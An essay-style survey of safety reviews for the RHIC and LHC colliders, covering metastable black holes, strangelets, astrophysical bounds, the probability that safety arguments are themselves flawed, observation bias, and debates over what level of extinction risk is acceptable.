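All of this concerns a black hole that keeps growing until it has consumed its host. In August 2008 the physicist Rainer Plaga described one that would stop growing at an intermediate size, once it radiated energy as fast as it absorbed it. His paper, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, builds on a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a small black hole decays much more slowly than Hawking's formula predicts. Plaga's black hole would not destroy a white dwarf, so the existence of old white dwarfs is not evidence against it. On the Earth, however, its radiation might do enormous damage.

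Giddings and Mangano replied within the month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), arguing that the scenario was inconsistent. In a revised version of his paper, Plaga complained that they had still not cited any work on the approach that Casadio and Harms used, and that they still wrote that black holes must be short-lived "on very general grounds". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also records that Giddings and Mangano had responded to only some of his arguments.

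After discussing the question with both Giddings and Plaga, Casadio and Harms argued against catastrophic growth at the LHC in Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*. Their conclusion deserves considerable weight because they had built the model, but it rests on theory. Plaga was right that the evidence from white dwarfs does not cover every black hole one can imagine, and for the kind he proposed, the case for safety depends on getting the physics of the black hole itself right.

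*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* objects more broadly that the safety argument kept changing from one review to the next. It did, and that is a reason to ask how often such arguments go wrong. But the 2008 reviewers kept the 2003 panel's argument that any black holes would evaporate, and added a second argument in case that one failed. This left CERN in a better position than in 2003.

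In 2018 the team at CMS, one of the LHC's two large detectors, reported that it had found no black holes in collisions at 13 TeV and had excluded masses of up to about 10 TeV in some theories with extra dimensions. The team searched for the burst of particles that a black hole would give off as it decayed. A stable, neutral black hole would leave the detector without a trace, so the result is only indirect evidence against that kind. It makes theories in which the LHC could produce black holes, whether decaying or stable, less likely.

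A larger collider would require repeating the analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed 100 TeV machine, about seven times the LHC's design energy. In their abstract, they report ruling out only electrically charged black holes, which are the easier case.

### What a dangerous strangelet would need

Strangelets are harder to rule out by calculation, because physicists have a complete theory of the force between quarks but cannot solve it for a lump of quark matter. The idea that strange matter might be stable goes back to papers by Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so when many up and down quarks crowd together, some must take high-energy states. Turning a few into strange quarks lowers the total energy by opening up new low-energy states,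 but also raises it because strange quarks are heavier. Nobody can reliably calculate which effect is larger.

Even if strange matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei, the nuclei would not turn into it by themselves. Changing one or two quarks makes a nucleus less stable, so dozens would have to change at the same moment.

Busza and colleagues list four conditions that must all hold for RHIC to be dangerous. Strange matter must be stable in large amounts. Very small lumps of it must last at least long enough to come to rest, about a ten-millionth of a second. A heavy-ion collision must be able to make such a lump. The lump must also be negatively charged.

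A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them and gather a cloud of electrons, like an unusual atom, but a negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then absorb another. The committee knew of "no absolute barrier" to this growth once it had started. It thought a negative charge extremely unlikely, because the strong forces between quarks that would produce one also tend to break the strangelet apart. Ellis and colleagues agreed in 2008 but admitted there was no rigorous proof.

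Making a strangelet looked even harder. A strangelet is cold and loosely bound, while the fireball in a heavy-ion collision is extremely hot, and physicists compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace. In earlier experiments at Brookhaven, each extra proton or neutron made a nucleus about 50 times rarer among the debris, and each strange quark seemed to make it about five times rarer again. At those rates, a negative strangelet the size of a light nucleus, with as much matter as 20 protons and neutrons and with 22 strange quarks, would turn up once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. The plan for RHIC was 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, which gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of making one. The committee considered arguments of this kind, rather than those from cosmic rays, the main reason for confidence.

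### The Moon and the supernovae

Cosmic rays offered a check that depends less on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron, so heavy cosmic rays have been hitting heavy nuclei there for five billion years. Collisions in the Earth's atmosphere don't provide the same check, because the atmosphere consists of light nuclei. If a collision on the Moon had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be a small ball of strange matter.

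The strength of this bound depends on which collisions can make a strangelet. Busza and colleagues considered four cases, combining iron or "gold" cosmic rays (they counted all very heavy nuclei as gold) with the energy of RHIC or the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator. Strangelets made on the Moon would be moving fast, and most would break up before they stopped, so the team allowed for a millionfold loss compared with RHIC.

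| Collisions that can make a strangelet | Number on the Moon so far | Bound on the risk over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |

The arithmetic for the top row is simple. One in a million of 10²⁸ collisions leaves 10²², none of which made a dangerous strangelet, so the chance per collision is below about 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹. (The figures quoted in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* are ten times higher.)

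The bottom row is closest to what RHIC would do, but its bound of 1 places no limit on the risk. The committee preferred the top row because theory and experiment both suggested that strangelets are easier to make at low energy and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them. Those reasons are sensible, but they rely on some of the theory that the Moon argument was meant to make unnecessary.

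Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the separate CERN paper of that autumn, found a worse problem with the lunar bound. Collisions might make strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of mass of the two nuclei. At RHIC, such a strangelet would be nearly still in the laboratory and could settle into the surrounding metal. On the Moon, where cosmic rays strike stationary nuclei, it would move at almost the speed of light and shatter against the next nucleus. The Moon's survival would then be no evidence that RHIC was safe. Busza and colleagues called this assumption "bizarre", since nothing known about such collisions supports it, but they accepted that it defeats the lunar bound.

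Dar and colleagues therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in space. Occasionally two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet head-on, and a strangelet made that way would be slow. It would drift with the surrounding gas and end up inside a star when the gas collapsed to form one. There it would convert the star to strange matter, releasing about a hundred times as much energy as a supernova releases in light and motion, so astronomers would notice.

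The estimate of the rate was deliberately pessimistic. It counted only collisions between lead or gold nuclei, and only at RHIC's energy or above. If p is the chance that one such collision makes a slow strangelet, then over ten billion years each cubic centimetre of the galaxy would have collected about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars and no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years. Strangelet explosions could have gone unnoticed only if they were at most half as frequent as supernovae, so p must be less than 10⁻¹⁹.

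At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, that puts the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. Dar and colleagues instead said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is confusing. If the true risk were as high as the bound allows, a run of that length would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet, which would be as likely to appear in the first year as in the last. They also considered stars that burn up too slowly to look like supernovae, and in the most pessimistic version the 500 million years falls to five million. The paper does not discuss whether such risks are small enough when the whole world is at stake.

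The supernova argument also has a gap, because it assumes that a strangelet lasts for the millions of years it takes a star to form. A strangelet that decayed after, say, a second would vanish harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have ample time to stop and start absorbing nuclei. Busza and colleagues credit Wagner and the physicist Adrian Kent with correspondence on this point. The committee thought this scenario contrived, because it estimated that strangelets that break up in this way do so in less than about a ten-millionth of a second. But it conceded that, in the worst case, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

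Each gap undermines only one of the bounds. The Moon bound still holds if strangelets are short-lived, because they would have as long to react there as at RHIC, and the bound from space still holds if they are made at rest. To escape both bounds, strangelets would need a peculiar way of forming and a lifetime in the right range, on top of the four original conditions. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, collected possible flaws in the bounds but said that these left the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets untouched. That seems fair. The bounds were less solid than first presented, but the case for RHIC's safety had never rested on them alone.

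The same method gives a much weaker bound for the LHC, because its lead collisions have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's and cosmic rays that energetic are much rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller. They didn't state the resulting bound, but applying that factor to their figure for RHIC gives only about one in 10,000 a year. They advised improving the argument before the LHC started. One way was to accept that iron collisions are as good a test as lead collisions, which would strengthen the bound by a factor of about 10¹¹.

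### What RHIC's collisions added

By 2008 RHIC had been running for eight years, so Ellis and colleagues could use measurements where the first reviewers had relied on extrapolation. The debris from its gold collisions contained different particles, including those with three strange quarks, in the proportions expected from a source at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Nuclei, and strangelets if they exist, fall apart at a small fraction of that temperature.

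RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and the same description worked for those collisions. This supported the committee's 1999 decision to treat iron on the Moon as a fair substitute for gold. The data also counted against "distillation", the one proposed process that might have favoured strangelets at high energy. In distillation, the fireball cools slowly by giving off particles from its surface and leaves strange quarks behind, but the real fireball flew apart in about 10⁻²³ seconds.

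The most useful finding for the LHC was that the surplus of quarks over antiquarks, which a strangelet needs, becomes less dense as collision energy rises. The surplus comes from the original nuclei, and at higher energies it spreads over a larger volume. It was less dense in RHIC's fireballs than in those at older, less powerful machines, and theory predicted that it would be less dense still at the LHC. The LHC should therefore be less likely than RHIC to make a strangelet, contrary to the usual worry that a more powerful machine is more dangerous. This largely makes up for the weak supernova bound.

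Ellis and colleagues estimated the risk of producing strangelets by considering ordinary nuclei, which should be easier to make. They put the chance that the fireballs of the entire LHC programme would produce even one nucleus of ten particles at 10⁻¹³. A direct search at RHIC had found no strangelets, but this ruled out only a rate of more than one in a million of the most violent gold collisions. That limit alone would still have allowed thousands of strangelets over the life of the machine.

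The estimate of 10⁻¹³ assumed that the LHC's fireballs would behave like RHIC's. Ellis and colleagues pointed out that the first thousand lead collisions would be enough for an initial test of this assumption. The LHC began colliding lead in 2010. In 2016 the team at ALICE, the detector built for those collisions, reported that light nuclei became about 300 times rarer with each added proton or neutron, a steeper fall than the factor of 50 the Brookhaven committee had used in 1999.

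## Allowing for mistakes in the safety argument

An upper bound holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Even a careful argument can contain an unnoticed mistake, and the chance of that is usually far larger than the tiny probabilities in its conclusion. Kent raised this problem for RHIC in 2000, writing that anyone who claims a risk is below some figure needs at least that much confidence in every hypothesis behind the claim. When the danger is a global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high".

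In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed the problem as a formula and applied it to the LHC. All three worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity as a whole.

### The formula

Suppose a safety review puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Let X stand for the disaster, and A for the claim that the review's argument is sound. The review has calculated P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. But a decision-maker needs to know P(X), the probability of the disaster whether the argument is sound or not:

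P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, P(not A) is the probability that it is unsound, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is unsound. The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so only the numbers are open to dispute.

In one example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the review's own figure. The total chance of disaster would hardly change even if the review had called the disaster impossible.

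A mistake could also have made the review's figure too high. But if the figure is one in a billion, the true value can be lower by at most one in a billion, while it could be higher by far more. Correcting for possible mistakes hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three: its theory, its model and its calculations. A theory is general, like Newton's account of gravity. A model applies the theory to a particular case, such as one asteroid's path past the Earth, and has to leave things out. Neither needs to be exactly right, only accurate enough for the question. If slips in arithmetic have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or the model, then

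P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct.

"Probing the Improbable" illustrates a failed theory with Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin worked from the planet's heat, before anyone knew that radioactivity adds to it. The paper's example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had not accounted for the lithium-7 in the fuel. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The example of a failed calculation is NASA's loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, which happened because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

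Such stories show that errors happen but not how often, so Ord and colleagues also looked for error rates. Cokol and colleagues had estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong. García-Berthou and Alcaraz found errors, mostly in rounding or copying, in about 11% of the statistical results they sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and colleagues concluded that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation was not unreasonable.

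These rates are a rough guide at best. Ord and colleagues concede that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones, and a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. But journals retract only papers whose flaws someone has noticed. Castle Bravo is a closer parallel because it was a physics experiment whose designers knew the stakes were high.

The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The argument's bound on the risk from RHIC was much lower, at two in a billion per year. The Brookhaven committee's claim that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole stood for less than two years.

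The critics also made mistakes. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which points out mistakes in the RHIC papers, overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two. Johnson repeated the wrong figure in 2009 but later queried it, and Kent corrected it in 2015, eleven years after publication. The mistake did not affect Kent's conclusion, but it shows that a simple error can go uncorrected for years, even in a paper that scrutinizes other people's work.

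### A worked example for the LHC

Neither the 2008 review nor the black-hole paper behind it gives a probability of disaster. Mangano mentioned a figure in a talk at Oxford, and Johnson's later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports it as less than 10⁻⁴⁰. According to a note in the chapter, this is the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes, not the chance of a disaster.

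Numbers this small are easy to reach. If a star should have collected about 92 black holes, the chance that it collected none is e⁻⁹², or roughly 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone who initially gave dangerous black holes a probability of at most one half would, after learning that the star had survived, put it at 10⁻⁴⁰ or less. The example below therefore uses 10⁻⁴⁰ for P(X|A), and its other two inputs are invented for illustration.

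| | Argument sound | Argument unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.999 | 10⁻³ |
| Probability of disaster in this case | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Contribution to the total | about 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |

The total is about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If Mangano's figure were a trillion times smaller, the total would be practically the same. Evidence from more white dwarfs would reduce the total only by making the argument less likely to be unsound, or by making a disaster less likely if the argument is unsound.

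Ord and colleagues supposed that the acceptable limit was 1,000 expected deaths (the probability of disaster multiplied by the number it would kill). They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, the world's population at the time, so P(X), the probability of disaster, had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They granted, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 safety cases as good as the LHC's would contain a serious error. The LHC would then be acceptable only if P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given such an error, were below 0.15%, and they thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument. They concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final word, and that people from several disciplines should estimate the missing numbers.

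With the numbers in the table, however, the LHC passes easily, at about 6.5 expected deaths. The result depends mainly on P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to measure.

### Several arguments instead of one

A second argument reduces the danger of error if it can hold even if the first is wrong. Suppose three arguments each have a one-in-100 chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But if there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all three rest on the same false assumption, the chance that all three are wrong is at least one in 1,000, and adding a fourth argument with that assumption would not lower that minimum.

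Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. The argument from electric charge matters only if black holes do not decay, and the argument from growth rates and white dwarfs matters only if the black holes are also neutral. The arguments from decay and charge share some physics, but this helps the safety case because, as Ellis and colleagues note, black holes that could not decay probably could not lose their charge either.

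Parts of the safety case share other assumptions and sources, which weakens it. Giddings and Mangano used much the same physics to calculate how a black hole would grow in the Earth and in a white dwarf, so one mistake might affect both results. Johnson points out that they cite a single 2007 paper for five of their eight white dwarfs. Kent points out that the astronomical bounds on the risk from RHIC also rely on theory, so they may be wrong if theorists are wrong about strangelets.

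Ord and colleagues thought that good checking could cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They recommended that others independently redo the calculations, and that one team assess the risk while a second tries to show that the danger is real. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested two such teams in 2000. Kent wrote his paper on RHIC that year as a volunteer for the second team, which is perhaps why he found gaps that the official reviewers had missed.

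### Evidence that depends on our own survival

The cosmic-ray argument in particular is open to an error known as observation bias. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it, so people can only find that their own planet has survived, whether such disasters are rare or common. The Earth's long history is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raises the extreme possibility that a typical region of space is wiped clean every 10,000 years and ours has just been lucky. The Earth's survival alone does not seem to rule this out.

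The simplest remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom note that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and that astronomers can see many stars more than ten billion years old. This remedy doesn't work for vacuum decay, because nobody could see a bubble expanding at the speed of light before it arrived.

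For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would stay intact for long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the fraction of regions that would still be intact, where τ is the average time between catastrophes. They then calculated how likely an observer would be to live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. The chance is 5% if τ is 2.5 billion years and 0.1% if τ is 1.1 billion years. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place no more than about once in a billion years.

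To apply this to colliders, they used the Brookhaven review's claim that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. This gave an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent disputed both steps. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about the rate. The method works only for a disaster that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Kent is right about this, but a vacuum bubble is such a disaster. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum bubbles.

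Kent also replied that, on cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven figures support a factor of only ten, not 1,000, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. This matters for strangelets, but for vacuum decay even 1,000 is extremely cautious because, by the Brookhaven committee's count, natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by more than 10³⁵ to one.

The arguments in the collider reviews differ a great deal in how far they depend on our own survival:

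| Evidence | Danger it addresses | Exposure to observation bias |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth and the Sun still exist | Charged black holes; monopoles | High |
| No vacuum bubble has reached us | Vacuum decay | High, but the Earth's formation date helps |
| The Moon still exists | Strangelets | Uncertain, since its destruction might have killed us too |
| Few stars explode | Strangelets | Low |
| Old white dwarfs and neutron stars still exist | Neutral black holes | Low |

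Ellis and colleagues did not separate these. They followed their count of cosmic-ray collisions on Earth with the words "and the planet still exists", which is the most vulnerable version of the argument. This is easy to fix, because the galaxy contains about 10¹¹ stars of roughly the Sun's size, which would also have stopped charged black holes. The white-dwarf argument, which matters most for neutral black holes, is hardly affected.

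Ord and colleagues wrote that RHIC had run for five years on "a flawed safety report" before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the bias. That is true but sounds worse than it was, since the Brookhaven committee relied mainly on theory for strangelets and also cited the supernova argument. Ord and colleagues also quote the corrected bound of 10⁻¹² without mentioning Kent's objections to it. Those objections support their general point, because the corrected argument also needed repair.

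### Does the method prove too much?

The most important reply is that P(X|not A) may be tiny, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. When the committee's claim about black holes failed in 2001, the LHC did not become dangerous, because other reasons for thinking it safe remained. Similarly, a mistake in the age of a white dwarf would not make black holes any more likely to form, survive or grow quickly.

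I think this reply is largely right about the LHC. If P(X|not A) were 0.15%, about one in every 670 experiments with a faulty safety argument would destroy the Earth, which seems much too high as a starting point. But the reasons for a low P(X|not A) are further arguments from physics, and physicists could be wrong about those too. These arguments can support a lower estimate of the remaining risk, but nobody can use them to show that it is as small as 10⁻⁴⁰.

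The other common reply is that the method could forbid anything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made a similar joke about the LHC, saying that quantum mechanics gives it a minuscule chance of producing dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls the dragon comparison a straw man, because the critics' fear came from specific theories in which the LHC makes black holes. He wants courts to consider the chance that a safety argument is wrong, but he also warns that doubting all science because scientists have been wrong before "proves too much". He would reserve the doubt for theories that are new or still changing quickly.

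Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. They suppose a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and readers should take safety reviews at face value. In their example, the remaining 10% chance that it is right would still raise the risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Signs that a review has ignored the problem

One warning sign is a conclusion stronger than any argument could support. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. Ellis and colleagues, relying on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger". Johnson writes that, according to a CERN official, the laboratory told its staff to call the probability zero rather than very small.

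A review that calls a disaster "impossible" without giving numbers still depends on its assumptions being right. A review that gives a tiny probability has the same problem unless it also states how likely its assumptions are to be wrong. Readers can also check whether the review identifies which arguments share assumptions or data, whether anyone outside the team has redone the calculations, and whether the review counts the Earth's survival as evidence.

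Reviewers do better when they state what would have to be false for the danger to be real, and then work out what would happen if it were false. Busza and colleagues promised to show "where and how the laws of physics must be bent" to escape their bounds. Giddings and Mangano went further and worked out what would happen if black holes did not decay.

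## Deciding how small a risk is small enough

Once reviewers have put an upper bound on a risk and allowed for mistakes in their argument, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. No law set an acceptable level for the colliders, and neither laboratory asked its reviewers to propose one. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes five fields in which researchers faced this problem and finds a suggested level in only three, one of them artificial intelligence. The acceptable levels proposed or implied for physics range from one in 10,000 to one in ten billion trillion a year.

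### Three in a million

The oldest of these levels comes from the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, some of the physicists building it worried that the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller and two colleagues at Los Alamos calculated that this would not happen. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed and recommended further work, but gave no figure for the risk.

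In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the atomic bomb project's main laboratories. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. It was slightly lower, so the work continued. AI Impacts calculates that this limit was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. Compton also told Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than "to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that rules out any risk at all, which seems inconsistent with a limit of three in a million.

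Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that such a figure had ever existed. After the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the story in 1975, he replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He also said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (which misquotes the figure as one in three million). In 2000, Bethe gave a different explanation, telling Adrian Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

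In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure of three in a million, because he lived for three years after the article came out and never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's lives. This seems likely. The figure is not evidence about the physics, because nobody could have derived it from Teller's calculation, but it shows how large an actual risk, rather than an upper bound, one senior scientist found bearable. Compton was weighing that risk against losing a war to the Nazis, and no physics experiment has a justification like that.

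### What the collider physicists called safe

The physicists who reviewed RHIC had no war to justify taking a risk, and they described the risk in words rather than judging it against a stated limit. Dar and colleagues called their result, which comes to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, "a safe and stringent upper bound". They did not say what would have been too high, but they must have had some idea, because they had first calculated that the Moon's survival limited the risk to about one in a thousand over five years. They put the word "only" in quotation marks when they reported that figure, and went on to look for a lower one.

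Busza and colleagues were more relaxed in the first version of their Brookhaven review, in October 1999. They wrote that two of their less favourable assumptions about strangelets still left "a comfortable margin of error". Under one of those assumptions, the risk could have been as high as one in 10,000 over the life of the collider, or 600,000 expected deaths.

Nobody would knowingly call that comfortable, and in 2015 Kent suggested how the mistake might have happened. The committee had assumed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, and had calculated that cosmic rays would then have left about 10,000 on the Moon, on average. The chance of the Moon collecting none, and so surviving, would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The Moon's existence is therefore overwhelming evidence that a disaster at RHIC is not *certain*. But if the chance of a disaster at RHIC were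 one in 10,000, the Moon would have collected only one dangerous strangelet on average and would have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of collecting none, so its survival would be unremarkable.

After Kent objected, the committee tightened its bounds by a factor of ten and removed the reassuring words. It wrote in the new version, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit", and added that the theoretical arguments alone were enough. Kent accepted that this corrected the science, but not that it corrected the public record. He believed the government had let RHIC proceed partly because of the first version. That is doubtful, since the Department of Energy had signed the operating papers before the committee reported. But Brookhaven's web pages still directed readers to the uncorrected version in April 2003.

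Other physicists had earlier avoided naming an acceptable level of risk. In January 1978, a committee in Berkeley, California, considered whether an accelerator there might create a super-dense form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. The members agreed unanimously that the accelerator would not, and saw "no need for special precautions" against the remote possibility. Kapusta (2008) reprints their one-page paper in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*.

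### Counting expected deaths

Kent's main criticism of the RHIC papers was that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of killing all six billion people then alive amounts to 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, for example by leaking radiation, and guessed that most people would set the limit below ten deaths.

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists who had derived the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent defends the multiplication using two standard principles of risk analysis. The first is that risk-averse people prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance. The second is that the loss of many lives together is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. If both principles hold, a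 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain.

De Rújula's reaction is easier to understand from one person's point of view. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year, and hardly anyone worries about that. But a laboratory director is deciding for everybody, so the total across all those people seems the right measure.

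Kent argues that a risk is negligible only if the expected deaths are well below one, so a risk to all six billion people must have a probability well below one in six billion. As a guide to what a regulator might demand, Kent uses the British rules for storing solid nuclear waste. These required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. An accident causing such harm would typically kill about five people, so the rules tolerated about 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the world population of six billion gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Kent rounds to a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the risk of killing everyone.

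The weak point in Kent's argument is the step from five people to six billion. The waste rules limit the risk to each person in a small group, and RHIC would have met that standard easily, since Dar and colleagues' bound is only 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent's much stricter limit depends on the assumption that the permitted risk should shrink in proportion to the number of people it could kill.

This limit doesn't account for people not yet born. Under the same British rules, future people deserved at least as much protection as those alive now, and Kent agrees. Suppose ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. Then 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ people are still to come, ten million times as many as are alive today. Dividing the limit by ten million gives 10⁻²² a year.

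Kent admits that this is controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss if future people never exist. He suggests that readers test their own view by asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for *almost* everyone to die, on a planet that stayed habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so people who answer yes must value future lives highly.

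Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered a looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid impact. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Kent puts the risk of extinction from such an impact at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Dar and colleagues' bound falls inside this range, so whether RHIC passed would have depended on how deadly one thought such an impact would be.

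Kent finds it unconvincing to argue that a risk is acceptable because natural risks are much larger. Everyone will die of something within about 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not be excused on the grounds that far more people die naturally. Asteroid impacts are also avoidable, because people could learn to deflect asteroids.

Kent did not expect everyone to agree on a single number, but wanted a better procedure for setting acceptable levels of risk. Under Kent's proposal, the levels would be agreed in advance, and serious research into whether an experiment could meet them would take place well before it was due to start. Experts with no stake in the experiment would be included. Otherwise the level is whatever seems reasonable to the scientists a laboratory happens to consult. The episode of the "comfortable" margin supports this. The committee's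 physics needed only modest changes, but the committee badly misjudged what the numbers meant, and nobody at Brookhaven seems to have been responsible for catching the error.

### Putting a price on the world

Kent compared the risk with what regulators tolerate elsewhere, and the American judge Richard Posner compared it with what the experiment was worth. In the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Posner worked out the costs and benefits of RHIC in dollars. Johnson sets out the inputs:

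- The research is worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over ten years after discounting (counting later money as worth less than present money).
- Building and running the collider costs $1.7 billion.
- The chance of a disaster is one in ten million a year, or one in a million over ten years.
- Human extinction costs $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. This is $50,000 for each of six billion people, doubled to allow for future lives.

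The risk therefore costs $500 million, a millionth of $500 trillion. Subtracting that and the $1.7 billion in other costs from the $2.1 billion benefit leaves a net loss of $100 million, so Posner suggested that the experiment might not be worth running.

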